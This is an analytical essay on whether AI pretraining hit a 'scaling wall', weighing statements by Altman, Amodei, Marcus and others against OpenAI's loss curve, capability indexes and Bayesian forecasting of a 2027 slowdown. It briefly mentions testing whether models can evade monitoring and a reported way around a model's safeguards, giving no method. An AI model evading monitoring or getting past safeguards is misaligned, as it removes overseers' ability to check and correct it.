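Altman wrote "there is no wall" in reply to a post in which Marcus said he had been right about diminishing returns. The statement is vague, but a generous reader could take it to mean that the best models would keep improving at least as fast as before.

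Amodei said on Lex Fridman's podcast that people had objected at every stage of scaling, and that he had seen this often enough to believe "probably the scaling is going to continue". In Kent's table, "probable" means about 75%. An Anthropic spokesperson told Time that the company had seen no "signs of deviations from scaling laws". The company's statement directly contradicts Marcus, but it describes one company's private data.

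Two researchers at Epoch AI separated pretraining from AI as a whole more carefully. Ege Erdil thought that scaling alone might not be enough, because each tenfold increase in scale needs new innovations. But he thought AI progress needn't slow overall. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, had talked to people at OpenAI and Anthropic and suspected that their disappointment came from expecting too much. Some had thought AI would already be able to write a PhD thesis.

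Sevilla's suspicion shows that the press reports were ambiguous. "Diminishing returns" could mean that a new model's loss was higher than the scaling law predicted, which would be evidence against the law. It could also mean that the loss matched the prediction but the model was less useful than people had hoped. In that case the law still held, and the labs had only misjudged which abilities a model with that loss would have.

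### What a reader could have known at the time

Almost everyone's public claims suited their own interests. Amodei said that if Anthropic couldn't produce more powerful models, "we've failed deeply as a company". Sutskever had recently founded Safe Superintelligence, which had less money and computing power than its rivals and would benefit if those mattered less. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in the company. Marcus had been warning of a wall since 2022. The leaks about Orion deserved more weight than any of these statements, because OpenAI had no reason to want them published.

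There were public signs of trouble with the largest models. Anthropic had promised a new version of its biggest model, Opus, by the end of the year, but Amodei now declined to give a date. Google had updated its mid-sized Gemini model but not its largest one. However, the companies might instead have been short of chips. Sevilla pointed out that GPT-4 used about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and came out 33 months later. Another hundredfold increase would need up to a million chips, more than any known cluster contained. GPT-4 was less than two years old, so it was too early to expect a successor on that scale.

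By November 2024, it was reasonable to conclude that pretraining had probably slowed but that AI progress as a whole probably hadn't. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September, and it beat GPT-4o on several benchmarks even though OpenAI had apparently built it on a model of similar size.

Readers who waited until December 20, when OpenAI announced o3, could have drawn the second conclusion much more safely. Altman had probably seen early results from o3 when he denied that there was a wall, but readers couldn't tell whether he was bluffing.

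### The losses that OpenAI published

OpenAI's chart covers 13 models. The company measured their losses on a fixed snapshot of its own code kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The loss dropped from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, then changed little for almost three years, with GPT-4.5 the main exception at 0.876. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4 had been in March 2023. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and went below 0.8 during 2026.

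*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, fits two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The slower rate is an average of one early drop and a long flat stretch. Between GPT-4 and o3, which came out two years apart, the loss fell by less than 0.01. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

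OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automated research, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki says that after the company upgraded a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical questions began appearing one after another in a Slack thread. He expects more new abilities at losses between 0.7 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. At METR's rate, OpenAI would reach that range from 0.76 in about five or six months.

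AI models improved a lot while their loss barely changed. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the loss fell by only 0.002, while the AECI score rose from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, but its score was only 10 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss as one another, but they score 130, 133 and 140, according to IT之家.

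These scores come from Anthropic's own index, but Epoch AI's public index matches it closely. Epoch AI gives o1 142.7 and o3 147.1, while Anthropic gives them 142.5 and 149. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 136.6 (o1-mini) in mid-November 2024 to 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) a year later. That 17-point gain in the year after the wall stories was about twice the yearly gain before 2024. Models without reasoning training gained only about 6 points a year, so a reader who followed only those models would have missed the speed-up.

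OpenAI accounted for most of the speed-up at first. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated Epoch's index by company and found that Anthropic's models didn't accelerate in 2024 but did in late 2025, by about the same amount. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL started producing gains later at Anthropic. If so, METR may have attributed too much of the doubling it found at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in research.

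### Whether pretraining stopped working or OpenAI stopped scaling it

Scaling laws relate loss to compute, but OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so its flat stretch doesn't show that the laws failed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data to confirm that pretraining never hit a plateau, but would still like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

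OpenAI wasn't increasing pretraining compute for much of that time. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Continuing the pattern with GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 arithmetic operations, but Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch's Josh You calculated that a run that size would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The company needed those chips to serve users and run experiments, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into ability. Anthropic also limited its training compute, using less than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

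GPT-4.5 is a better test, because OpenAI did scale it up. It was also the model in the leaks, as Altman confirmed in February 2025 by saying OpenAI had called it "Orion" internally. Its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4o's, so larger runs still helped. But many people found the model disappointing when it came out that month, and You believes OpenAI itself thought it was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

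It is harder to say whether GPT-4.5 also fell short of the scaling laws. If it took ten times the compute of GPT-4o, which is a guess, the Chinchilla law predicts that it should have removed at least 30% of GPT-4o's reducible loss, the part above the floor. OpenAI has since reached a loss of about 0.76, so the floor can't be higher than that, and GPT-4o's reducible loss must have been at least 0.144. GPT-4.5 removed 0.028 of it, or at most 19%. On these assumptions, GPT-4.5 missed the law's prediction as well as people's hopes, as Marcus said. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law to different text, and OpenAI may have expected a smaller gain on its own code.

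### Doubts about the loss figures

OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the change. If the new tokenizer uses longer pieces, the model makes fewer predictions for the same code, but each is harder. If it needed 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.877 on GPT-4's scale, and the improvement over GPT-4 would be 0.033 instead of 0.006. Some early progress might not show up in the flat stretch. This wouldn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which use the same tokenizer.

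The test data are another weakness. OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small and that results on code are a poor guide to the overall ability of early models like GPT-2. The small size matters less than it might seem, because every model predicts the same text, so much of the luck in choosing that text cancels out. A change in training data would be a bigger problem. If the 2026 models were trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's own, their loss on this test could fall sharply without a similar gain in biology or law.

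Changes in training data probably account for much of the progress in pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the models on ten sets of test questions rather than by loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. Their largest training runs were about ten million times smaller than 10^26 operations, so the exact ratio may not apply to frontier models, but loss is still an unreliable way to compare frontier models trained on different data.

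Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. Capability measures give the suspicion some support, since neither the ECI nor METR's new index shows a break in early 2026. If models had begun to improve several times faster in pretraining, their scores should have reflected some of that improvement.

METR researchers proposed an explanation in a short note on December 5, 2026. They think models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. That skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays flat, as it did in 2024 and 2025. For the explanation to hold for 2026, gains from that skill must have slowed just as pretraining sped up, which would be quite a coincidence. METR describes such notes as unfinished research that has had less review than its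 reports.

Anthropic's losses are a partial check on OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that they also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's losses were already falling while OpenAI's were nearly flat. The companies used different data, so an error in OpenAI's test wouldn't affect Anthropic's curve. Some of the acceleration is therefore probably real, but the factor of seven is much less certain.

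Only the flat part of OpenAI's curve is relevant to the 2024 claims of a scaling wall. The main reason to question that part is the tokenizer. The doubts about training data mostly concern the steep part.

### Anthropic's reply and OpenAI's reasons for publishing

OpenAI published the data to support its proposal for shared limits on AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has drawbacks as a limit. Loss doesn't depend on RL, so a limit on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also warns that labs could manipulate it, as tends to happen when a measure becomes a target. He would rather combine safeguards such as capability tests after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside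 auditors stationed at labs, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to build its successor.

The same argument applies to the forecasts of 2024. Someone at OpenAI who knew only the loss of every model the company would train in 2025 would have wrongly expected a poor year for AI. Even insiders with access to the most confidential numbers could make bad predictions if they looked at only one kind of training.

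Kaplan works for a competitor, which is a reason to check his examples. But the losses of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 come from OpenAI, and Epoch's public index lists similar capability scores. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that other competitors objected too. Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief says the labs' scores aren't directly comparable.

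OpenAI's motives are mixed. Altman called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI also wanted to stay in the news and set the standard that rivals would have to follow. The steep fall in 2026 supports the company's case for limits, and OpenAI didn't publish the curve in 2025, when it was nearly flat. The steep part therefore deserves more scepticism than the flat part. The flat part is close to a statement against interest, because it shows that OpenAI's base models had barely improved for most of the time since GPT-4. It also gives competitors research information that OpenAI could have kept secret.

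### Who was right

The verdicts below on pretraining depend on whether the loss of OpenAI's models fell much from 2025 onwards. The verdicts on AI as a whole depend on whether the best ECI score rose more slowly in the year after November 2024 than before.

| Speaker | Pretraining | AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| People quoted on Orion | Orion was a disappointment: right | Progress may not continue: wrong |
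| Sutskever | Gains have levelled off: mostly right until early 2026, then wrong | No forecast of a slowdown |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | More compute brings less: probably right for 2025 | Wrong, if they meant all compute |
| Marcus | Models are missing the laws' predictions: possibly right about Orion | "Stuck": wrong |
| Altman | Nothing checkable | Nothing checkable; right on a generous reading |
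| Amodei | Scaling will "probably" continue: right, though slowly at OpenAI in 2025 | Right |
| Anthropic's spokesperson | No deviation from scaling laws: not checkable without compute figures | No forecast |
| Erdil | Scaling alone may not be enough: right | Needn't slow: right |

Erdil did best, because he was right about both pretraining and AI as a whole. He also had less to gain than the executives and investors. If Amodei's "probably" meant 75%, his forecast about AI as a whole gets a Brier score of 0.06. Sutskever gave no date. His claim was a good forecast for the following year, but if he meant that pretraining had permanently stopped producing gains, it failed after about 15 months.

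In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus wrote in May 2026 that his 2022 essay about a wall had concerned "the limits of pure scaling", and he credited much of the recent progress to symbolic tools such as code interpreters. His description of the essay is reasonable, but it doesn't justify his 2024 remark that AI seemed to be stuck.

His explanation for 2026 is also incomplete. A base model uses no code interpreter when it predicts the next token, yet the losses of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models seem to have fallen faster that year. Scaling alone doesn't fully explain the gains either, because OpenAI attributes its own to research as well as computing power.

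Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the closest description of OpenAI's loss curve when he spoke to Time about whether a few months of weak results meant anything. "You could hit a plateau and then hit extremely rapid gains," he said. His remark isn't scored as a prediction because he said only that this could happen.

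## Combining statements and evidence into one estimate

The reverse of Singer's remark also holds, since the rapid gains of 2026 don't rule out a plateau in 2027. A reader can estimate that risk by starting with how often growth has slowed before, then adjusting for what people say and what evaluators measure. For example, the question could be "Will the best ECI score grow at half its 2026 rate or less during 2027?"

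The estimate has to start with a criterion for a slowdown, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds models and tests. In one Epoch table, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 and leads every other model up to mid-2026. In Epoch's analysis of how long each model stayed on top, it scores 161.0, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro. A workable rule is to take the first version of the index published after March 1, 2028, find the best score among models released by the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027, and compare the two yearly gains. Because all the scores come from one version, recalculation can't create or hide a slowdown.

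The gain for 2026 isn't final yet, but by the end of June the best score had risen 7.4 points since December, in line with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year. If that pace holds through December, growth in 2027 would have to drop to about 7 points to count as a slowdown. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year, so a slowdown would roughly mean a return to the pace before reasoning models. Measurement error could also decide the result. If each score has an error of about 2 points, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 7 or less about one time in seven.

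### A starting probability from past years

These are the gains in the best score over twelve-month periods since GPT-4, worked out from Epoch's table.

| Twelve months ending | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 0.3 |
| June 2024 | 3.8 |
| September 2024 | 10.5 |
| December 2024 | 16.5 |
| March 2025 | 18.1 |
| June 2025 | 17.5 |
| September 2025 | 13.4 |
| December 2025 | 12.4 |
| March 2026 | 13.9 |
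| June 2026 | 15.0 |

Two of the ten periods show a gain of 7 points or less, which suggests a base rate of 20%. But neighbouring periods share nine of their twelve months, so the table contains only about as much information as three separate years. Both low figures also come from the same 352 days, when no model beat GPT-4. Epoch AI found that no later model had led for more than 98 days, and that the median lead was about seven weeks.

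The question compares one year's growth with the previous year's, and how often growth has fallen by at least half depends on when the year starts. In an older Epoch AI dataset that goes back to late 2021, the best score rose 9.6 points in 2022, 7.2 in 2023, 16.5 in 2024 and 11.7 in 2025, so none of the three comparisons shows a fall that large. Counted from March to March, one of three does, because growth fell from 7.2 points in the year to March 2023 to 0.8 in the next.

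With so few cases, statisticians often use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to the count. Under this rule, none in three becomes one in five (20%), and one in three becomes two in five (40%). Both figures are probably too high, because the rule starts by assuming that a halving is as likely as not. Several labs also now compete at the frontier, so one disappointing model is less likely to slow the index for a year. A starting estimate of 15% is reasonable, but so is anything from 5% to 30%.

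### Updating on a denial, a measurement and an admission

Evidence changes the odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If S is the slowdown and E is a piece of evidence, then

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(\text{not }S\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not }S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid\text{not }S)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, and it is easiest to follow by counting cases.

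If growth has a 15% chance of halving in 2027, it halves in 300 of 2,000 possible versions of that year. If an executive has an 85% chance of denying that a slowdown is coming when one is, and a 95% chance when one isn't, he denies it in 255 of those 300 cases and in 1,615 of the other 1,700. Growth halves in 255 of the 1,870 cases with a denial, or 13.6%, so his denial lowers the estimate by about 1.4 percentage points.

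Next, an independent evaluator tests unreleased models in spring 2027 and finds them improving as fast as in 2026. The chance of that result is 0.2 if growth is going to halve and 0.7 if it isn't. That leaves 51 of the 255 cases where growth halves and about 1,130 of the 1,615 where it doesn't, so the estimate falls to 4.3%.

Suppose instead that the executive had admitted a slowdown. If he must either admit it or deny it, the probability of an admission is 0.15 if growth halves and 0.05 if it doesn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Growth halves in 45 of the 130 cases with an admission, so the estimate rises from 15% to 35%. Before he speaks, there is a 93.5% chance that the estimate will fall slightly and a 6.5% chance that it will rise a lot. Weighted by those chances, the two possible estimates still average 15%. A reader who expects to lower the estimate whatever the executive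 says has therefore made a mistake.

The next table changes one input at a time and shows the estimate after both the denial and the measurement.

| Change | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| Start at 5% | 1.3% |
| Start at 30% | 9.9% |
| The executive would deny a real slowdown only half the time | 2.6% |
| The executive would deny it 95% of the time either way | 4.8% |
| The measurement has a 0.1 chance under a slowdown | 2.2% |
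| The measurement has a 0.5 chance under a slowdown | 10.1% |

The starting figure and the quality of the measurement affect the result most. Even a large disagreement about the executive's honesty changes it by only about two points, so it is rarely worth arguing about at length. The last row shows the effect of timing. An evaluator who tests models early in the year could easily get a good result even if growth collapses in the autumn, so an early test should get a ratio closer to 1.

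### When several speakers are one source

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something to the ones before it. The ratio for a second statement is

$$\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,S)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\text{not }S)}$$

If three executives at the same company all rely on one internal result, then once the first has spoken, the other two would say the same thing whether or not a slowdown was coming. The second and third statements therefore have ratios of 1, and the estimate stays at 13.6%. If each executive had separate evidence, the three statements together would lower it to 11.2%.

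The error is much worse with strong evidence. The evaluator's measurement alone lowers the estimate from 15% to 4.8%. Someone who read about it in three newspapers and counted it three times would reach 0.4% and be almost certain on the basis of a single test.

Most cases fall between full dependence and none. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in 1985 that n experts whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth about

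$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, five executives are worth about 1.2. With a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number are worth no more than two.

Many reports and reactions can rest on a single source, as they did with OpenAI's loss data. Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, The Free Press Journal and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) all reported on Pachocki's post. Mowshowitz collected reactions from Altman, METR's staff and others, and concluded that the data should make people more confident that progress is accelerating. All of these reports and reactions depend on one company's measurements, so if Ord is right that the shape of the curve is an artefact, none of them is evidence of acceleration. Anthropic's loss figures count as a partly separate source.

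The ECI and METR's time horizon both rely on work that is easy to check. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that they may also share a measurement artefact that explains the 2024 acceleration in both. Developers and testers choose benchmarks partly according to what current models can do, so a change in the choice of tests could bend both curves. Together, the two results are therefore stronger evidence than either one alone, but weaker than two independent results would be.

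### Whom a non-expert should trust

A reader who can't judge the technical arguments still has to assign the ratios. The philosopher Alvin Goldman addressed this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of the experts' competence, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

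Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice who can't check the premises. Goldman thinks a novice can notice which expert answers objections and which avoids them, although a quick talker may just be good at debating. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because novices can often check predictions they couldn't have made. Someone who knows no astronomy can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Novices can check a forecast about the ECI in the same way, provided somebody has written down the criterion for judging it.

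Goldman is most sceptical of relying on how many people agree. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence, however many there are. For the same reason, an executive who repeats a colleague gets a ratio of 1. David Coady objected that followers may have chosen their guru well, in which case their choice is evidence. AI staff choose their employers with some knowledge of the field, but optimists are also more likely to join, so agreement among staff is weaker evidence.

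Other philosophers ask what two equally competent people should do when they disagree. David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. He argues that if they have been equally reliable in the past, each should be about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Adam Elga defends a similar "equal weight" view. Thomas Kelly disagrees, because one friend may have done the sum correctly, and treating both answers alike ignores this. An outsider who can check the working should give more weight to the answer it supports, but otherwise has little choice but to average the two.

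People in the AI dispute are rarely equals in this sense. Pachocki has seen training runs that Bengio hasn't, and Bengio doesn't depend on OpenAI's success. Elga notes that in messy disputes each side tends to think the other is wrong about many related questions, so neither accepts the other as a peer. Altman and Marcus presumably see each other this way. An outsider can still give both sides equal weight, but only as a default until there is evidence about who has been more accurate.

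### Averages and weights

Suppose three independent forecasters put the chance of a slowdown at 4%, 15% and 40%. The plain average is 19.7%. Averaging the logarithms of their odds instead produces an estimate of 14.5%, because this method gives more weight to the first forecaster's confidence. It is also more easily distorted, since one careless answer of 0% would make the combined estimate 0%.

Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a version of the second method in 2014 on forecasts from more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical questions. Their version also moved the combined estimate away from 50%, and it outperformed several competitors, including simple averages. This adjustment makes sense when people have different pieces of information, because each would be more confident if they knew what the others know. There is much less reason to make it for lab executives who read the same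 benchmarks and talk to the same investors.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, proposed a stricter approach in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give low, middle and high values, meant as their 5%, 50% and 95% points. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

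Cooke then calculates two scores. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, deviate from this pattern at least as much. The information score is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight. Someone as overconfident as the finance chiefs whose 80% ranges were right 36% of the time would lose nearly all influence after about ten questions.

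Researchers dispute how much this improves on a simple average. In 2008 Clemen repeatedly left out one test question, set the weights from the others and checked how well they predicted the missing answer. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, a margin that luck could explain. *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Abigail Colson and Cooke, 2017) used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Most of the advantage came from narrower ranges, and equal weights did better on calibration alone. Cooke was testing his own method, which is a reason for some caution, but chance would produce a result that lopsided only about once in a thousand tries.

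Cooke's method mostly fails for lab leaders because there is too little data. Even Amodei has only one scored forecast. The best available compromise is to group speakers who share a source, give each group equal weight, and move towards performance weights for anyone who builds up ten or more scored forecasts. To apply Cooke's method properly, someone could ask executives and critics for ranges on a dozen benchmark scores due within six months.

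### Two live forecasts for 2027

In his November post, Pachocki suggested that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027". As The Free Press Journal summarises his reasoning, deep learning research could see the same kind of rush as mathematics did after OpenAI upgraded its model. Deep learning has a history of simple ideas that people overlooked for years, so a good enough model might find many of them at once.

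The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect, because a computer can check a proof with little computing power or time, but a lab has to train models to find out whether a pretraining idea works. OpenAI's own figures show that its agents are unevenly prepared for such work. They succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. On research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, so these weaknesses may not last.

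OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the remaining 60% would have to be at least 1.67 times as productive with agents as without. METR's figures for Anthropic imply a similar multiple of 1.6. But OpenAI's question was hypothetical, and a team asked to lose 40% of its members would probably think first of the least productive. Actual use also suggests that researchers value the agents. The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September.

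Pachocki defined neither "avalanche" nor "fundamental", so his forecast needs a criterion. One possible criterion is whether OpenAI's loss on the same test data falls faster during 2027 than the 0.156 a year METR calculated for 2026. He said only that this could happen, so a miss would count little against him. A success late in the year would also be weak evidence on the ECI question, since new methods take months to reach a released model, as they did with Gemini 4.

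Bengio's forecast is older and less specific. He told The Guardian there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning an unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly. In the same interview, as Landymore quotes it, he called a stall "a minority scenario" and "an unlikely scenario". NATO uses "unlikely" for probabilities of 10–40%, and the UN's climate panel uses it for 0–33%. "Clear possibility" suggests Bengio wasn't thinking of the bottom of those ranges, so 20% is a fair guess.

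He gave no date, and the date matters more than the exact percentage. A 20% chance spread evenly over four years is about 5% in any one year, but he may have meant 20% for the coming year alone. A starting figure of 15% lies between the two. Bengio formed his opinion largely from the same public record, so it is more useful as a check on that figure than as another likelihood ratio.

The live evidence can then go through the same arithmetic. The probabilities are judgements, and other people might reasonably choose different ones.

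| Evidence | Chance if growth will halve | Chance if it won't | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past twelve-month periods | – | – | 15% |
| METR finds Anthropic improving about twice as fast | 0.4 | 0.6 | 10.5% |
| Pachocki's forecast, with OpenAI's loss and agent data | 0.6 | 0.75 | 8.6% |

Both ratios are fairly close to 1, partly because METR's findings end in October 2026 and a fast 2026 raises the standard that 2027 has to meet. OpenAI's loss is also a poor guide to the ECI, since it fell steeply during 2026 without any visible break in the index. Amodei's statement that progress has sped up gets no row because METR examined his company's data directly. The estimate shouldn't go much below 8.6%, because AI shares fell sharply in the autumn and none of the past periods included a collapse in funding.

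### Adding the chance of a deliberate slowdown

The 8.6% covers technical causes. The index could also slow because governments or labs hold models back, and that depends on politics, so it needs its own estimate. If T is the chance of a technical slowdown and D is the chance that a deliberate one halves growth when there is no technical one, the total is

$$T+(1-T)\,D$$

Governments have already intervened. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, the White House used export controls in June 2026 to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Later that month, it told OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6's public release and approved early customers one by one. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim called this the clearest sign yet that the United States had a licensing regime for frontier models.

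Neither step had much effect on the index. Fable 5 kept its score. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.6's release to July 9, about two weeks after the reports of the delay, and the best version of GPT-5.6 scored lower than Fable 5 anyway. A government would have to keep several leading models from the public for months to halve a year's growth in the index. The index would then slow even if the labs' unreleased models kept improving, so anyone using the result as evidence about technical limits would have to check for such restrictions.

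Labs could also agree to slow down, but The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer accepting the limits Pachocki proposed. Mowshowitz quotes Altman pointing out that the labs agreed to set safety standards under the White House Accords, but safety standards don't necessarily slow development. A limit on loss wouldn't cover reinforcement learning, so it might not slow the ECI's growth either.

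A D of 5% therefore seems reasonable, and it brings the total to about 13%. With D at 10%, the total would be about 18%.

The two terms can move in opposite directions. If Pachocki's avalanche arrives early in 2027, T might fall to 3%, but alarmed governments might raise D to 15%, and the total would also be about 18%. News of faster progress could then make a lower ECI gain more likely, and a reader who had only the combined number would find it hard to explain why.

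### Mistakes that distort the estimate

Dismissing a claim because of the speaker's motive often does little harm when the speaker offers no data. Ignoring the executive's denial leaves the estimate at 15% instead of 13.6%. Dismissal does more harm when the speaker supplies data. A reader who ignored the evaluator's measurement because the evaluator wants more funding would stay at 13.6% when the evidence supports 4.3%. The right way to account for a motive is to ask how often someone with that motive would produce the same evidence if the claim were false.

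Deferring to rank also fails, because Bengio and LeCun are both known as "godfathers" of AI and they disagree about whether language models can get much further. Rank within a company is no better a guide, because a chief executive is senior to the chief scientist but has usually seen fewer of the experiments. Altman's praise for Pachocki's post, for example, added no evidence to it.

Double counting is easy to miss when the starting figure already includes the evidence. The 15% starting figure uses the whole history of the ECI, so a reader who lowers it because the index rose 15 points in the year to June 2026 counts that year twice. A reader who averages Bengio's 20% into the starting figure and later applies a likelihood ratio for his interview also counts his view twice.

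Changing the criterion after the result is known is the most tempting mistake, because there is nearly always a good excuse. If the best score rises by 6 points in 2027, optimists could say that the tests had become too easy, and if it rises by 14, sceptics could say that benchmarks don't measure real work. Either group may be right. Both points are worth making before the year begins, as separate forecasts with their own criteria, but forecasters should still answer the original question as it was worded.

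A good forecaster will change the estimate often during the year. Suppose the best score has risen by 3 points or less by the end of June 2027. If that has a 60% chance when growth is going to halve and a 10% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 6 and the estimate rises from 13% to about 47%. A gain of about 5 points should move it much less, because the best score rose by only 4.8 points in the first half of 2025 and still gained 12.4 over the full year.
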